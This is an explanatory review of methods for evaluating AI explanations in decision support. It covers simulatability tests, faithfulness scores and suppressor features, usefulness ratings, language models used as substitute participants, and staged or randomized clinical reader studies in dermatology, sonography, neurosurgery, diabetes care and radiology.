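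People who saw the two-input formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions. They did not follow those predictions significantly more closely than others did, although doing so would have helped because the model was more accurate than they were. Two of the apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high. People who could read a formula corrected these mistakes less than people who saw only the output.

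The later experiments suggest why. When a note pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the difference between the groups almost disappeared. Participants who saw a formula also corrected the model better in an experiment where they priced the apartments themselves before seeing the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the details of the model overloaded people with information and distracted them from the details of the apartment.

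That complicates the attention account of the meal experiments. These participants had just worked out what the model would predict, so they had certainly attended to it, yet some of them still failed to notice that an apartment had three bathrooms but fewer bedrooms. An explanation has to direct attention to the features of the case that the AI handles badly, and making people think about the AI may not do this.

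Simulatability is also hard to measure. In forward simulation, many explanations reveal the model's output. LIME, for example, comes with the model's predicted probability. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed two tests that avoid this problem. In the forward test, people studied examples with explanations, then predicted the model's output for new inputs without explanations. In the counterfactual test, people saw an input, its output and an explanation, then predicted what the model would do if the input changed.

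Hase and Bansal had every participant predict a model's outputs for the same cases before and after seeing explanations, to measure the improvement. They chose equal numbers of right and wrong outputs, so someone who always gave the true answer would match the model only half the time. This avoids the problem with the 64% score in the meal experiment. The participants were 32 undergraduates, and the models either classified film reviews or used census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000.

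Only two of the five explanation methods showed a clear benefit in any comparison. LIME raised accuracy by 11 percentage points on the census data, and showing the most similar training example raised it by 10 points in the counterfactual test. But Hase and Bansal made 20 such comparisons, counting each method once for each dataset and once for each type of test, and at the usual 5% threshold chance alone would produce about one positive result. The confidence intervals are also wide enough that the other methods could have useful effects the study didn't detect. The study did not measure whether anyone made a better decision.

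Researchers now use simulation to test language models' explanations of their own answers. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses counterfactual simulation to compare these explanations with feature scores put into words. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) has both people and language models make the predictions. A high score on these tests would mean that an explanation helps someone predict the system's answers, but a physician who already has the answer would still need to know whether to believe it.

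### Formal scores

Formal scores, such as faithfulness and sparsity, require no participants. Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model relied on. Researchers usually test it by removing the features that the explanation marks as important and measuring how much worse the model performs. Sparsity is how few features a model or an explanation uses.

For a faithful explanation to improve decisions, the highlighted features have to mean what the user takes them to mean. She also has to notice them and change her mind in cases she would otherwise have got wrong. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, show that the scores can fail at the outset, because a model may need a feature that contains no information about the answer. Suppose that a measurement x₁ equals the quantity a doctor cares about, y, minus a disturbance x₂ that is unrelated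 to y:

x₁ = y − x₂, so the model can recover y exactly by calculating x₁ + x₂

Removing x₂ ruins the predictions, so an explanation scores better on a faithfulness test if it marks x₂ as important. Yet x₂ by itself carries no information about y. Haufe and colleagues call such a feature a suppressor. They give the example of a disease linked to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure changes with age, the model uses age to correct the reading. A physician who sees "age" near the top of the feature list could easily conclude that the patient's age is evidence of the disease. LIME and SHAP can both mark suppressors as important, and sparsity does not prevent this, since the model above has only two inputs and needs both.

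Different formal scores also rank different explanation methods highest. Haufe and colleagues note that this lets developers pick a measure on which their own method does well.

The apartment experiments partially check both the faithfulness and sparsity scores. A linear model's formula is about as faithful as an explanation can be, because it describes exactly how the model works, yet people who saw it corrected fewer of the model's large mistakes. Reducing the inputs from eight to two made the formula easier to simulate but did not significantly improve how people used it. In an analysis planned after the results were in, the eight-input formula produced the largest errors in people's price estimates, so not showing people a long formula may help. The hotel-review experiment also casts doubt on the faithfulness score, since shading random words achieved about two thirds of the gain from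 the real heatmap. A fuller test would rank many explanations by faithfulness and compare that ranking with how well people decide when using them.

Haufe and colleagues are wary of using human performance as the only test. Experts might reject a correct explanation because it shows a pattern they do not know, or accept a wrong one because it sounds familiar. This objection is strong when the purpose is scientific discovery or finding faults in a model. But an explanation meant to support a decision has failed if experts reject it, even if it is correct, although knowing that it was correct would help a developer work out why they rejected it. Formal tests may therefore be most useful for catching explanations that are likely to mislead, such as a feature list full of suppressors, before anyone runs an experiment.

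### Trust and usefulness ratings

Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues observe that trust and understanding are among the qualities researchers measure most often when evaluating explanations. Ratings of these qualities can predict performance only if people can tell whether an explanation improved their decisions, which is hard to do without learning which decisions were right.

In the meal experiment, most people preferred the explanation with which participants missed more of the AI's errors. Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's output. A combination of four methods received some of the highest ratings but did not clearly improve participants' predictions. On film reviews, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. That range includes both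 zero and a relationship strong enough to be useful, so the result does not rule out a link.

Doctors' ratings have not done better so far. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe intravenous fluid and a drug that raises blood pressure for patients in vignettes based on hospital records. The patients had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each doctor saw 16 cases, some without help, some with the doses other doctors had chosen, some with an AI's recommendation, and some with the recommendation and a list of the features behind it.

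The AI's recommendation alone moved the fluid dose by an average of 90 millilitres per hour from what doctors prescribed without help, compared with 85 when the recommendation came with an explanation. Doctors rated the explanations about 2 out of 5 for usefulness, and those who gave higher ratings did not prescribe closer to the explained recommendations. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that such ratings are a doubtful way to assess explanations.

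The study supports a narrower conclusion. Sepsis treatment has no agreed correct dose, so the researchers measured how far the AI influenced doctors rather than whether it improved their prescriptions. One doctor might find an explanation useful because it convinces her to follow the AI, while another might find it useful because it lists an implausible reason and convinces him to ignore the AI. Both would give high ratings, but one would prescribe close to the recommended dose and the other far from it. Across many such doctors, usefulness ratings would not correlate with adherence even if every rating were accurate.

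To separate these cases, researchers need a standard for judging the advice. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* describes one, from an experiment in which physicians examine a mannequin and treat six simulated patients with sepsis. The experiment's designers labelled the AI's recommendations as safe or unsafe, and doctors in a pilot agreed with the labels 93% of the time. Researchers could use such labels to check whether doctors who call an explanation useful are also more likely to reject the unsafe doses.

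Ratings can still be useful for predicting whether people will use a system. A doctor who dislikes an explanation may turn it off, and then it cannot help her. But researchers need to check that prediction against actual use.

### Language models as substitute participants

Language models can replace people in any of these tests at a fraction of the cost. This works only if the model responds to differences between explanations in the same direction as the intended users. Two studies from 2026 examine when this happens.

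Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, had language models predict the outputs of text classifiers. Half of the test cases were ones the classifier got wrong, so always giving the correct label would score 50%. On several datasets, a language model scored above 70% when given only the task description and the label names, with no information about the classifier. It must have shared at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, presumably because the same texts were hard for both to classify.

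Adding explanations changed little. In a task that involved telling dentists, physicians and surgeons apart, one method explained "dentist" with words about teeth and dental degrees, while another used words about professors and scholarship. The language model scored 71.2% on average with either set of explanations. Poché and colleagues suspect that it was mostly solving the classification task itself. They could not rule out that the explanations contained little of use. However, the pattern appeared for three kinds of explanation and in three of the four language models they tried.

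Replacing the label names with "Class 0" and "Class 1" forces the language model to use the explanation, but the explanation that scores best is then one that reveals which label is which. Poché and colleagues built one that only named the predicted class. It beat every real method, even though it contained no information about how the classifier worked. They recommend including such an explanation as a control, testing on more of the classifier's errors, and using several language models.

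Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, went beyond simulation and asked whether language models could reproduce the results of human studies. They used 14 multimodal models, which can read images as well as text, and five studies, one for each purpose an explanation might serve:

- helping a developer improve a model
- teaching people something they can apply themselves
- calibrating reliance, so that people follow the AI when they should
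- recommending actions, for instance to someone whose loan application an AI has rejected
- keeping people engaged with a system such as a film recommender

Kenny and colleagues did not expect the models to match people's scores. They asked whether the models would put the explanations in the same order, and measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. With n conditions and no ties, and with d as the difference between a condition's two ranks, it is:

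ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

A language model can get every score wrong and still produce the right order. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people score 74% with explanation A and 70% with explanation B. A language model that scores 90% and 88% is off by 16 and 18 points, but it still puts A first. If it were off by 16 and 21 points, it would score 90% and 91% and put B first. Kenny and colleagues show that the order is safe whenever the model's two errors differ by less than the human scores do:

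|error for A − error for B| < |human score for A − human score for B|

The order can also stay the same when this condition fails, if the errors happen to widen the gap. But nobody can check the condition without the human scores, and it is hardest to meet when the human difference is small. Across 26 comparisons from four of the studies, the language models reproduced larger human differences more often than smaller ones. A substitute is least dependable for explanation effects of a few percentage points, like the 6 points in the meal experiment.

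The reliance test is the closest of the five to decision support. Kenny and colleagues rebuilt a human experiment by Valerie Chen and colleagues. In the original, people judged from census data whether someone had a high income, with either no AI advice, advice with feature scores, or advice with two similar cases. They did best with similar cases and worst with feature scores. The results for all 14 language models correlated positively with that order, with an average correlation of 0.67.

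Four of the 14 language models matched the human order of the three conditions exactly, and nine scored 0.5, which means they swapped two neighbouring conditions. These positive correlations are weaker evidence of agreement than they seem, because three of the six possible orders correlate positively with the human one. For six of the 14 models, the 95% interval included negative values. The differences between the published human averages were also not guaranteed to be significant, so part of the human order may have been noise.

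The control group had no AI advice, so any comparison with it combines the effect of the advice with the effect of the explanation. Only the comparison between feature scores and similar cases keeps the AI's prediction constant. The test therefore provides some evidence that language models can predict which of two explanations will work better for people, but it cannot show whether they can predict when an explanation is better than none.

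A second version of the test asked language models to identify people's professions from short biographies. The models did this so well without help that advice could barely improve their accuracy, a problem that Poché and colleagues describe, and Kenny and colleagues dropped this version from their main results. Similarly, a language model that can already diagnose most of the vignettes in a medical study would be a poor stand-in for a doctor who cannot.

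Another reason for caution is that the prompts in the reliance test told the language models to reason step by step before answering. If Buçinca and colleagues are right that thinking aloud makes people engage with an explanation they would otherwise skim, these prompts simulate an unusually attentive user.

Language models that matched human results for one purpose did not always match them for another. Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Claude 4.8 Opus matched the human order exactly in the reliance test, but each had a correlation of −0.5 with the human order in the study of model improvement, where the human participants were healthcare professionals. Kenny and colleagues recommend using language models to choose which explanations to test on people, but do not expect the models to replace human tests.

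### How to choose a proxy

These failures have a common source. In each case, the proxy differed from the end-task in something that affected how people used the explanation, such as what they could see or how much attention they had to pay. Haufe and colleagues propose starting from what users need to know and only then designing an explanation, and the same order works for choosing a proxy. For the melanoma system, it could go as follows:

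1. Name the decision. The dermatologist decides whether to biopsy a mole, so a proxy should ask something that bears on this choice. Asking whether the AI's verdict is right comes closer than asking what the verdict will be.
2. Name the user. If dermatologists will use the system, then dermatologists or trainees should do the proxy task. Lay people cannot recognise an implausible grey pattern.
3. List the information the user will have. She will see the photograph, the AI's verdict and perhaps the patient's history, but not the biopsy result. A proxy that reveals the true answer or hides the verdict changes what the explanation can add.
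4. Decide which errors matter. A missed melanoma is worse than a needless biopsy, so the proxy needs enough cases in which the AI misses a melanoma, and a separate score for them. An overall average would have hidden the difference between 63% and 48% in the meal experiment.
5. Test several explanations on both the proxy and the end-task, and compare the rankings.

Suppose that a team carries out the last step with four explanations, including randomly placed outlines as a control, and gets these invented results:

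| Explanation | Proxy: AI verdicts correctly judged right or wrong | End-task: balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Similar moles | 74% | 83% |
| Outlines with named features | 71% | 80% |
| Heatmap | 69% | 81% |
| Random outlines | 60% | 78% |

The two rankings differ only in the order of the middle two explanations, which gives a rank correlation of 0.8. On its own this is weak evidence, because four of the 24 possible orders would give a correlation at least this high, so a worthless proxy would have a one in six chance of doing so. Comparing more explanations would make a better test. The team should also work out how much accuracy it would lose by using the proxy to choose an explanation. Here it would lose none, since similar moles rank first on both measures. If the proxy had ranked outlines first, choosing them would have lowered balanced accuracy by 3 points.

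This check requires the expensive experiment that the proxy was supposed to avoid, so a proxy saves money only if the team then uses it to evaluate many more explanations. The team would also need to repeat at least part of the end-task experiment whenever the model or its users change, because a new model may make different mistakes and the best explanation can depend on how often the AI is right.

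## Reader studies that add the prediction first and the explanation second

Researchers often measure both the assistance effect and the explanation effect by having the same clinicians judge the same cases three times: alone, then with the AI's predictions, and finally with predictions and explanations.

This design measures the effects of the prediction and the explanation on each clinician as well as on the group, so it can show differences between clinicians that an average would hide. Comparing clinicians with themselves also makes the averages more precise. With separate groups, a few unusually skilled clinicians in one group could hide a real effect of a few points or create a false one.

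The unaided stage has to come first because a dermatologist who has seen the AI call a mole a melanoma cannot easily judge it as if she had not. The explanation comes last for the same reason, but clinicians then see explanations only after they have had the most practice.

### Two melanoma studies with different results

In the 2024 study, Chanda and colleagues gave each clinician images of 14 moles, half of them melanomas, plus a repeat of one of the 14. In the first stage, clinicians diagnosed each image, chose the features behind their diagnosis from a list and marked them on the image, which took up to half an hour in total. At least two weeks later, they saw the same images in the same order with the AI's prediction. After at least two more weeks, they saw the images with both the prediction and the explanation. The researchers did not tell them that the images were the same.

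Average balanced accuracy rose from 66.2% to 72.3% when clinicians saw the AI's verdict. Of the 109 clinicians who completed both of these stages, 77 improved and 31 got worse. Adding explanations raised the average to 73.2%. Of the 116 clinicians in that comparison, including seven who had joined at the second stage, 52 improved, 34 got worse and 30 did not change. The P-value was 0.34, so a difference this large would not be unusual if explanations had no effect. With 14 moles, one more correct diagnosis adds about 7 points to a clinician's score, so a rise of 0.9 points amounts to about one extra correct diagnosis for every eight clinicians.

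Explanations raised the clinicians' agreement with the AI from 77.1% to 79.5% of cases. When the AI was wrong, agreement rose from 63.0% to 67.9%, although that increase could be due to chance. These figures allow a rough check on whether the explanations helped clinicians tell the AI's correct verdicts from its incorrect ones.

The AI was wrong on about 19% of the test images. Before they saw explanations, clinicians disagreed with it on 37% of those, which is 7% of all cases. They disagreed with it on 22.9% of all cases, so the AI was wrong in about 31% of the disagreements and right in the other 69%. If clinicians had simply switched to the AI's answer in a random 2.4% of all cases, accuracy would have changed by:

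2.4 × (0.69 − 0.31) = 0.9 points

The small observed improvement is what one would expect if explanations made clinicians slightly more willing to follow the AI but no better at spotting its mistakes.

The eye-tracking study that Chanda and colleagues published in 2025 had only two stages, the first with predictions alone and the second with explanations added, so it measured the explanation effect but not the assistance effect. Each dermatologist judged 16 moles, again half of them melanomas, in the first stage and the same moles in the same order about three weeks later. Average balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (P = 0.013). Of the 76 dermatologists, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 did not change.

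The gain was similar in the study's two parts. Dermatologists tracked by webcam improved from 77.8% to 81.0%, and those who wore a dedicated eye-tracking device improved from 84.0% to 86.3%. The second gain was not statistically significant, but only 25 people wore the device.

Chanda and colleagues suggest three reasons why explanations helped significantly in 2025 but not in 2024:

- The 2025 participants only had to diagnose each mole, whereas the 2024 participants also rated their confidence and their trust in the AI.
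- The 2025 system was more accurate, with a balanced accuracy of 86.5% on test images compared with 81%.
- The 2025 system showed only its most confident explanation, whereas the earlier one showed every feature it had detected, including doubtful ones.

A more accurate AI should help in both stages, so it does not by itself explain a larger gain from the explanations. The number of explanations on the screen is a more promising reason, and researchers could test it by randomly assigning dermatologists to see one explanation or all of them. These two studies cannot show which factor was responsible because all three changed at once.

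The explanation stage also moved, from the clinicians' third reading of the images in 2024 to their second in 2025. If people improve most between their first and second attempts at a task, practice would have inflated the assistance effect in 2024 and the explanation effect in 2025. The 2024 clinicians had also spent the first stage looking for features from the same list that the AI's explanations used, so they may have had less left to learn from the explanations.

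The pattern of agreement also differed in the 2025 study. Among the 753 cases in the eye-tracking analysis, dermatologists agreed with the AI on 85.5% without explanations and 87.4% with them. If all the extra agreement had been with correct verdicts, it would have raised accuracy by only 1.9 points. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points in the whole study, so if these cases are typical, the dermatologists must also have rejected more of the AI's wrong verdicts. Good explanations could have this effect, but so could looking at the same mole a second time.

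Chance could also easily explain the difference between the two studies' explanation effects (0.9 and 2.8 points). The reported P-values imply a standard error of roughly 1 point for each effect, and so about 1.4 points for the difference. Among clinicians whose scores changed, 60% improved in 2024 and 63% in 2025. Both studies are compatible with an explanation effect of one or two points, including any contribution from practice.

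### Estimating the age of a fetus

The decision can also be a numerical estimate. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked ten clinicians to estimate gestational age (how far a pregnancy has progressed) from ultrasound images of the fetal head. Nine were sonographers and one was an obstetric registrar. Each judged 65 images in all three stages, with at least 24 hours between stages.

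The model estimated the fetus's age as a range of about two weeks, such as 18 to 20 weeks. Its explanation showed parts of training images that resembled parts of the new image, with heatmaps marking the matching areas. This was meant to let a clinician see that the fetus looked like earlier ones of a known age.

The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days alone to 15.7 days with the model's estimates, and then to 14.3 days with explanations. The second drop was not statistically significant (P = 0.6). The model's own average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better by accepting all of its estimates. However, they were at a disadvantage because sonographers normally measure the head and compare it with a growth chart, and are not trained to judge age by eye. The large effect of assistance may therefore not apply to their usual work.

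Nicolson and colleagues compared the stages with a test designed for separate groups, which loses the main advantage of studying the same people throughout. But they published each person's change in error between the last two stages, which allows a paired comparison. Error fell by an average of 1.4 days, with a 95% interval from a 4.5-day decrease to a 1.7-day increase. Explanations could therefore have reduced average error substantially or increased it slightly.

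With explanations, error fell for six clinicians, by up to 7.1 days, and rose for four, by up to 4.6 days. One of the clinicians who improved most agreed with the model on 49% of images without explanations and 98% with them. Another clinician wrote that the explanations made them lose interest in the algorithm's opinion, so they stopped revealing its predictions. Their agreement with the model fell from 97% to 69%, and their error rose by 4.4 days. An explanation can evidently do harm by discouraging someone from using a prediction that would have helped.

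Nothing the researchers recorded before the explanation stage, such as age or clinical experience, predicted who would benefit. Clinicians who afterwards rated the explanations as more helpful tended to have improved more, with a correlation of −0.74 between their rating and the change in their error. With only ten participants, one or two could account for much of that correlation. By contrast, the ratings of the intensive care doctors studied by Nagendran and colleagues did not predict how closely they followed the AI. The researchers in the fetal study could measure improvement because they knew the right answers.

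Explanations also left the clinicians slightly more confident in their own estimates. On a five-point scale, their average confidence was 3.18 when they worked alone, 3.33 with predictions and 3.39 with explanations. Nicolson and colleagues note that some may have felt surer because they were doing the task for the third time. The clinicians' trust in the model did not rise. In the 2024 melanoma study, explanations increased clinicians' confidence in their diagnoses by about 12%, again without a significant gain in accuracy.

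### Measuring how far people follow a numerical estimate

When the answer is a number, a clinician can follow the AI part of the way. Researchers measure this with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − model's estimate)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sonographer first estimates an age of 182 days. The model's estimate is 222 days, and after seeing it she settles on 206. Her weight of advice is:

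(182 − 206) / (182 − 222) = 0.6

A value of 0.6 means that the reader moved 60% of the way from her first estimate to the model's. A value of 0 means she did not move, 1 means she adopted the model's estimate, and above 1 means she went past it. A negative value means she moved away from it. In the fetal study, the average was 0.65 with predictions and 0.71 with explanations, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

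The staged design can exaggerate this measure because the first and final estimates come from separate sittings. If the sonographer's first estimate happened to be far too low, her next would probably be nearer the truth even without help. A good model's estimate would also be near the truth, so the formula would count her own correction as following the model's advice.

The weight of advice does not show whether a clinician was right to follow the model. That is easy to judge when the model's verdict is either right or wrong, but an estimate of age is almost never exactly right. Nicolson and colleagues therefore check whether the model's estimate was closer to the truth than the clinician's unaided one. They count a decision as appropriate reliance if she moved towards a better estimate or did not move towards a worse one. Under-reliance is failing to move towards a better estimate, and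 over-reliance is moving towards a worse one.

If the true age in the example is 212 days, the sonographer's first estimate was off by 30 days and the model's by 10. She moved towards the better estimate, so her reliance was appropriate, and her final error was 6 days. But the definition depends on the direction of her move, not on her final error. If she had overshot to 250 days, she would still have ended up closer to the model's estimate than she began, and her reliance would count as appropriate even though her error had grown to 38 days.

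In the fetal study, clinicians relied on the model appropriately in 65.8% of decisions when they saw only its predictions and in 69.2% when they also saw explanations, again not a significant difference. With explanations, they under-relied on the model more often than they over-relied on it, which is consistent with their performing worse than the model.

### Brain tumours, insulin doses and the amount of explanation

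A team including Ru Guo and Ghassan Hamarneh asked 35 neurosurgeons to grade gliomas, a type of brain tumour, on 25 MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with a heatmap as well. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. The AI's accuracy was 88.0%, so the neurosurgeons nearly matched it before they saw a heatmap and could gain little more by following the AI more often. The team had chosen the heatmap method from 16 candidates using a formal score for how truthfully it reflected the model's decision process, but this did not produce a measurable benefit in grading.

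The neurosurgeon study shows why to separate the effects of the prediction and the explanation. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies and reported that explanations had a positive effect on decisions in 23 of the 34 that measured it. One of their two examples is the neurosurgeons' rise from 82.5% to 88.5%. But 5.2 of those 6 percentage points came with the prediction, and the reviewers note elsewhere that the heatmap added no significant improvement.

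He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, had eight clinicians choose insulin doses for 40 hospital cases. Their average error, measured against doses set by a panel of three specialists, was 1.14 units when they worked alone, 1.01 with the AI's recommended dose and 0.89 with an explanation as well. The recommendation and the explanation each reduced the error by about the same amount. Neither reduction was statistically significant by itself, although the total was. The study therefore supports the claim that the two together helped, but it cannot establish how much the explanation contributed.

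The improvement was significant only among the four junior clinicians. Confidence rose in both groups. The overall average was 7.18 out of 10 when clinicians worked alone, 7.79 with the recommendation, and 8.49 with the explanation. As in the melanoma and fetal studies, the evidence that explanations raised confidence was stronger than the evidence that they improved decisions.

He and colleagues also tried faulty explanations on ten cases. They shuffled the features and their supposed effects on the dose, then had experts check that the results made no medical sense. The benefit of AI help shrank and in some cases reversed, especially for junior clinicians. The real and faulty explanations both came in the third stage, so practice alone would not account for a difference between them. But the researchers measured benefit with a score that combined accuracy and confidence, so part of the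 difference may be that doctors felt less sure of their doses.

In *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024) showed varying amounts of explanation to 28 clinicians involved in breast cancer diagnosis and found that more explanation did not always improve trust or diagnosis. Ud Din and colleagues describe the result in stronger terms, saying that added detail made the explanations harder to understand and lowered diagnostic accuracy, and that the simplest version worked best.

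That decline supports the idea that showing less made the 2025 melanoma system more helpful. It also resembles the apartment experiments, in which people who saw the longest formula made the largest errors. However, tiredness could cause the same decline if clinicians see the versions in order of increasing detail.

### What else changes before the explanation arrives

In a study with a fixed order, the last subtraction measures more than the explanation:

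(third stage) − (second stage) = explanation effect + effect of everything else that changed

Practice is one of those other changes. Clinicians get used to the images, the software and the AI, even if nobody tells them which answers were right. After seeing the AI's predictions for 15 moles, a dermatologist has some idea of how often she agrees with it, and she may follow it more readily the next time. The rise in agreement in the 2024 melanoma study could have come from this familiarity rather than from the explanations.

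Repeated cases could bias the result in either direction. A dermatologist who remembers a mole may notice something she missed before, or she may repeat her earlier diagnosis without considering the explanation. Tiredness and boredom would tend to lower the last score. In a pilot for the eye-tracking study, participants tired when judging more than 20 images, so Chanda and colleagues used 16. They acknowledge that differences in participants' diligence could still have raised or lowered accuracy in either stage.

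If repetition improves performance overall, these studies overestimate the effect of explanations. The null results in the 2024 melanoma study and the neurosurgeon study would then be stronger evidence against a large benefit, and the positive result from 2025 would be weaker evidence for one. If boredom harms performance more than practice helps it, a helpful explanation could appear to have no benefit. None of the studies measured the effect of repetition, so the direction of the error is unknown.

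Judging the same cases twice also makes individual results harder to interpret, because people do not always give the same answer. In the 2025 study, 34 of the 76 dermatologists improved after seeing the explanations, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Suppose explanations had no effect, and each dermatologist changed an average of 0.8 of her 16 answers from wrong to right and 0.8 from right to wrong just by judging the moles again. By chance, about 25 would improve, 25 would get worse and the rest would stay the same. The real results are a little better than that, and they do not show that explanations harmed anyone. The changes in the fetal study are more reliable because each person judged 65 images, though they too include ordinary inconsistency.

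### How to separate the explanation from the order

The simplest remedy is a washout period, a gap long enough for people to forget the cases. The two melanoma studies left at least two weeks between stages, the insulin study at least one week and the fetal study at least 24 hours. Chanda and colleagues cite research that found physicians have limited memory for medical images, although that research used radiology scans rather than photographs of moles. A washout period does not remove the effects of practice or familiarity with the AI, because people can forget the cases and still remember how to use the software.

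Counterbalancing deals with those effects directly. After the unaided stage, half of the clinicians see predictions first and explanations later, and the other half do the reverse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that scores rise by 2.8 points between these two stages in the group that gets explanations second, and fall by 0.4 points in the group that gets them first. Practice raises the later score in both groups, while the explanation raises the later score in one group and the earlier score in the other:

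explanation effect = (2.8 − (−0.4)) / 2 = 1.6 points

practice effect = (2.8 + (−0.4)) / 2 = 1.2 points

A study that used only the first group would have reported an explanation effect of 2.8 points. The calculation assumes that the explanation stops helping once it disappears from the screen. If dermatologists learn from it to notice grey patterns, those who see it first will keep some of the benefit in the next stage, and counterbalancing will make the effect look too small. None of the melanoma, fetal or insulin studies counterbalanced the order, and the neurosurgeons also went through the three conditions in sequence.

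Researchers can also use fresh cases in each stage, so that clinicians can't rely on memory. They then have to rotate the sets of cases between clinicians, so that differences in difficulty don't favor one stage. Each of these studies showed clinicians the same cases again. The eye-tracking study could have used fresh cases without giving anyone more images to read, because it already had three sets of 16 moles. Each dermatologist could have judged one set with predictions and a different set with explanations. Fresh cases would not remove the effect of practice, so they work best with a counterbalanced order.

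The most direct check is a group that repeats the prediction stage without seeing an explanation. If this group's balanced accuracy rose from 80% to 82% while the explanation group's rose from 80% to 83%, the explanation effect would be 1 point rather than 3. The group would also show how many people get better or worse just from judging the same cases again. Researchers need to know this before saying that an explanation harmed particular clinicians. None of the melanoma, fetal, neurosurgeon or insulin studies included such a group. The faulty explanations in the insulin study came closest, but they can't substitute for no explanation because a misleading explanation can itself make decisions worse. Randomly assigning clinicians to different forms of help from the start also avoids confusing the effect of the explanation with that of repetition, though researchers then can't compare the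 same clinician's performance with and without an explanation.

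## Randomized trials that give different physicians different forms of help

Randomly assigning physicians to separate groups removes the problem of order because each physician works in only one condition. Practice and tiredness still affect physicians, but about equally in every group, so these effects cancel out when researchers subtract one group's average from another's.

The subtraction still picks up chance differences in skill and every other difference between the groups:

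(explanation group) − (prediction group) = explanation effect + effect of any difference in the predictions + effect of anything else that differed + chance

Recruiting more physicians shrinks the chance term but not the others.

### Four groups of radiologists

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized experiment with 101 radiologists in the United States. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 cases, taken from a series of picture puzzles for doctors in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case had a few sentences about the patient and one or two CT or MRI images. The radiologists typed a diagnosis in their own words, and only fully correct answers counted.

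One group worked without AI. The other three each saw text that GPT-4 had produced in response to a different prompt. The first prompt, the standard one, was "Diagnose the patient." The second was an instruction for GPT-4 to list possible diagnoses with a comment on each, and the third was to explain its diagnosis step by step.

| Form of help | Radiologists | Average length of the AI's text | AI's own accuracy | Gain over no AI, in percentage points (95% interval) |
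|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24 | – | – | – |
| Standard output | 24 | 63 words | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| Ranked list of five | 30 | 209 words | 65% for the first entry, 80% for the whole list | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 189 words | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |

The 12.2-point gain combines the assistance effect with the explanation effect. The difference between reasoning and the standard output, 7.2 points (95% interval 0.3 to 14.2), is the closest figure to an explanation effect. Physicians given reasoning also scored 9.7 points higher than those given the ranked list. *Medical diagnoses* (2026), LMU University Hospital's press release about the study, presents the result as evidence of how AI explanations help doctors.

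The interval around the 7.2 points runs from almost no benefit to a very large one. It implies a standard error of about 3.5 points, so two groups of this size with identical help would differ by at least 3.5 points about a third of the time. Four groups also allow six comparisons, and this one's P-value of 0.040 would not be significant after the usual corrections for multiple comparisons. When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for the radiologists' experience, computer skills and similar characteristics, the advantage over the standard output was significant only at the 10% level.

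The standard output averaged 63 words and sometimes included a short rationale, although the study's abstract describes it as having no explanation. One patient, for example, was a woman with a mass in her right eye. In the sample outputs that Spitzer and colleagues print for her, the standard prompt produced three short paragraphs that cited the masses in her eye and liver before concluding that she had metastatic cancer, possibly from a melanoma in the eye. In cases like this one, the experiment compared a short explanation with a long one. If short explanations help at all, the 7.2 points would understate how much reasoning helps compared with a prediction alone.

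The diagnoses in the same sample outputs differ, which could make the 7.2 points too high. The reasoning prompt led the model to a firm diagnosis of melanoma that had spread from the eye, which was essentially right. The standard output listed "metastatic carcinoma" first and raised the melanoma diagnosis only as a possibility. Radiologists who accepted the AI's main conclusion without reading the supporting argument could therefore have given more complete answers if they were in the group that saw the reasoning output.

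### How much could better diagnoses explain?

Asking a language model to reason can change its answer as well as add an explanation. In this experiment, the model was right in 16 of the 20 cases with reasoning and in 15 with the standard output. Spitzer and colleagues report that this difference was far from statistically significant (P = 0.705), which is relevant to whether the reasoning prompt makes GPT-4 more accurate in general. But the radiologists saw these particular outputs, so the extra right answer shown to the reasoning group could still account for some of any difference in performance between the groups.

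A rough estimate of how much that extra right answer helped depends on how often radiologists are correct when the AI is right and how often they are correct when it is wrong. When the AI was right, radiologists in these two groups gave its diagnosis between 81% and 94% of the time, so 90% is a reasonable figure for the first rate.

The second number is harder to find, because a radiologist who rejects a wrong diagnosis may replace it with another wrong one. But the study reports that the model alone outperformed every group of radiologists, so the reasoning group must have scored below the model's 80%. Radiologists in that group adopted at least 90.8% of the model's right diagnoses, which accounts for at least 72.6 points of their score (0.80 × 0.908). The fifth of cases that the model got wrong can have added at most about 7 points, so the radiologists were right in fewer than 40% of those.

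Suppose that radiologists respond to right and wrong advice in the same way in both groups, and that the cases on which the two outputs differed were typical. A 5-point rise in the AI's accuracy would then raise the radiologists' accuracy by:

0.05 × (0.90 − 0.40) = 2.5 points, if they were right in 40% of the cases that the AI got wrong

0.05 × (0.90 − 0) = 4.5 points, if they were right in none of them

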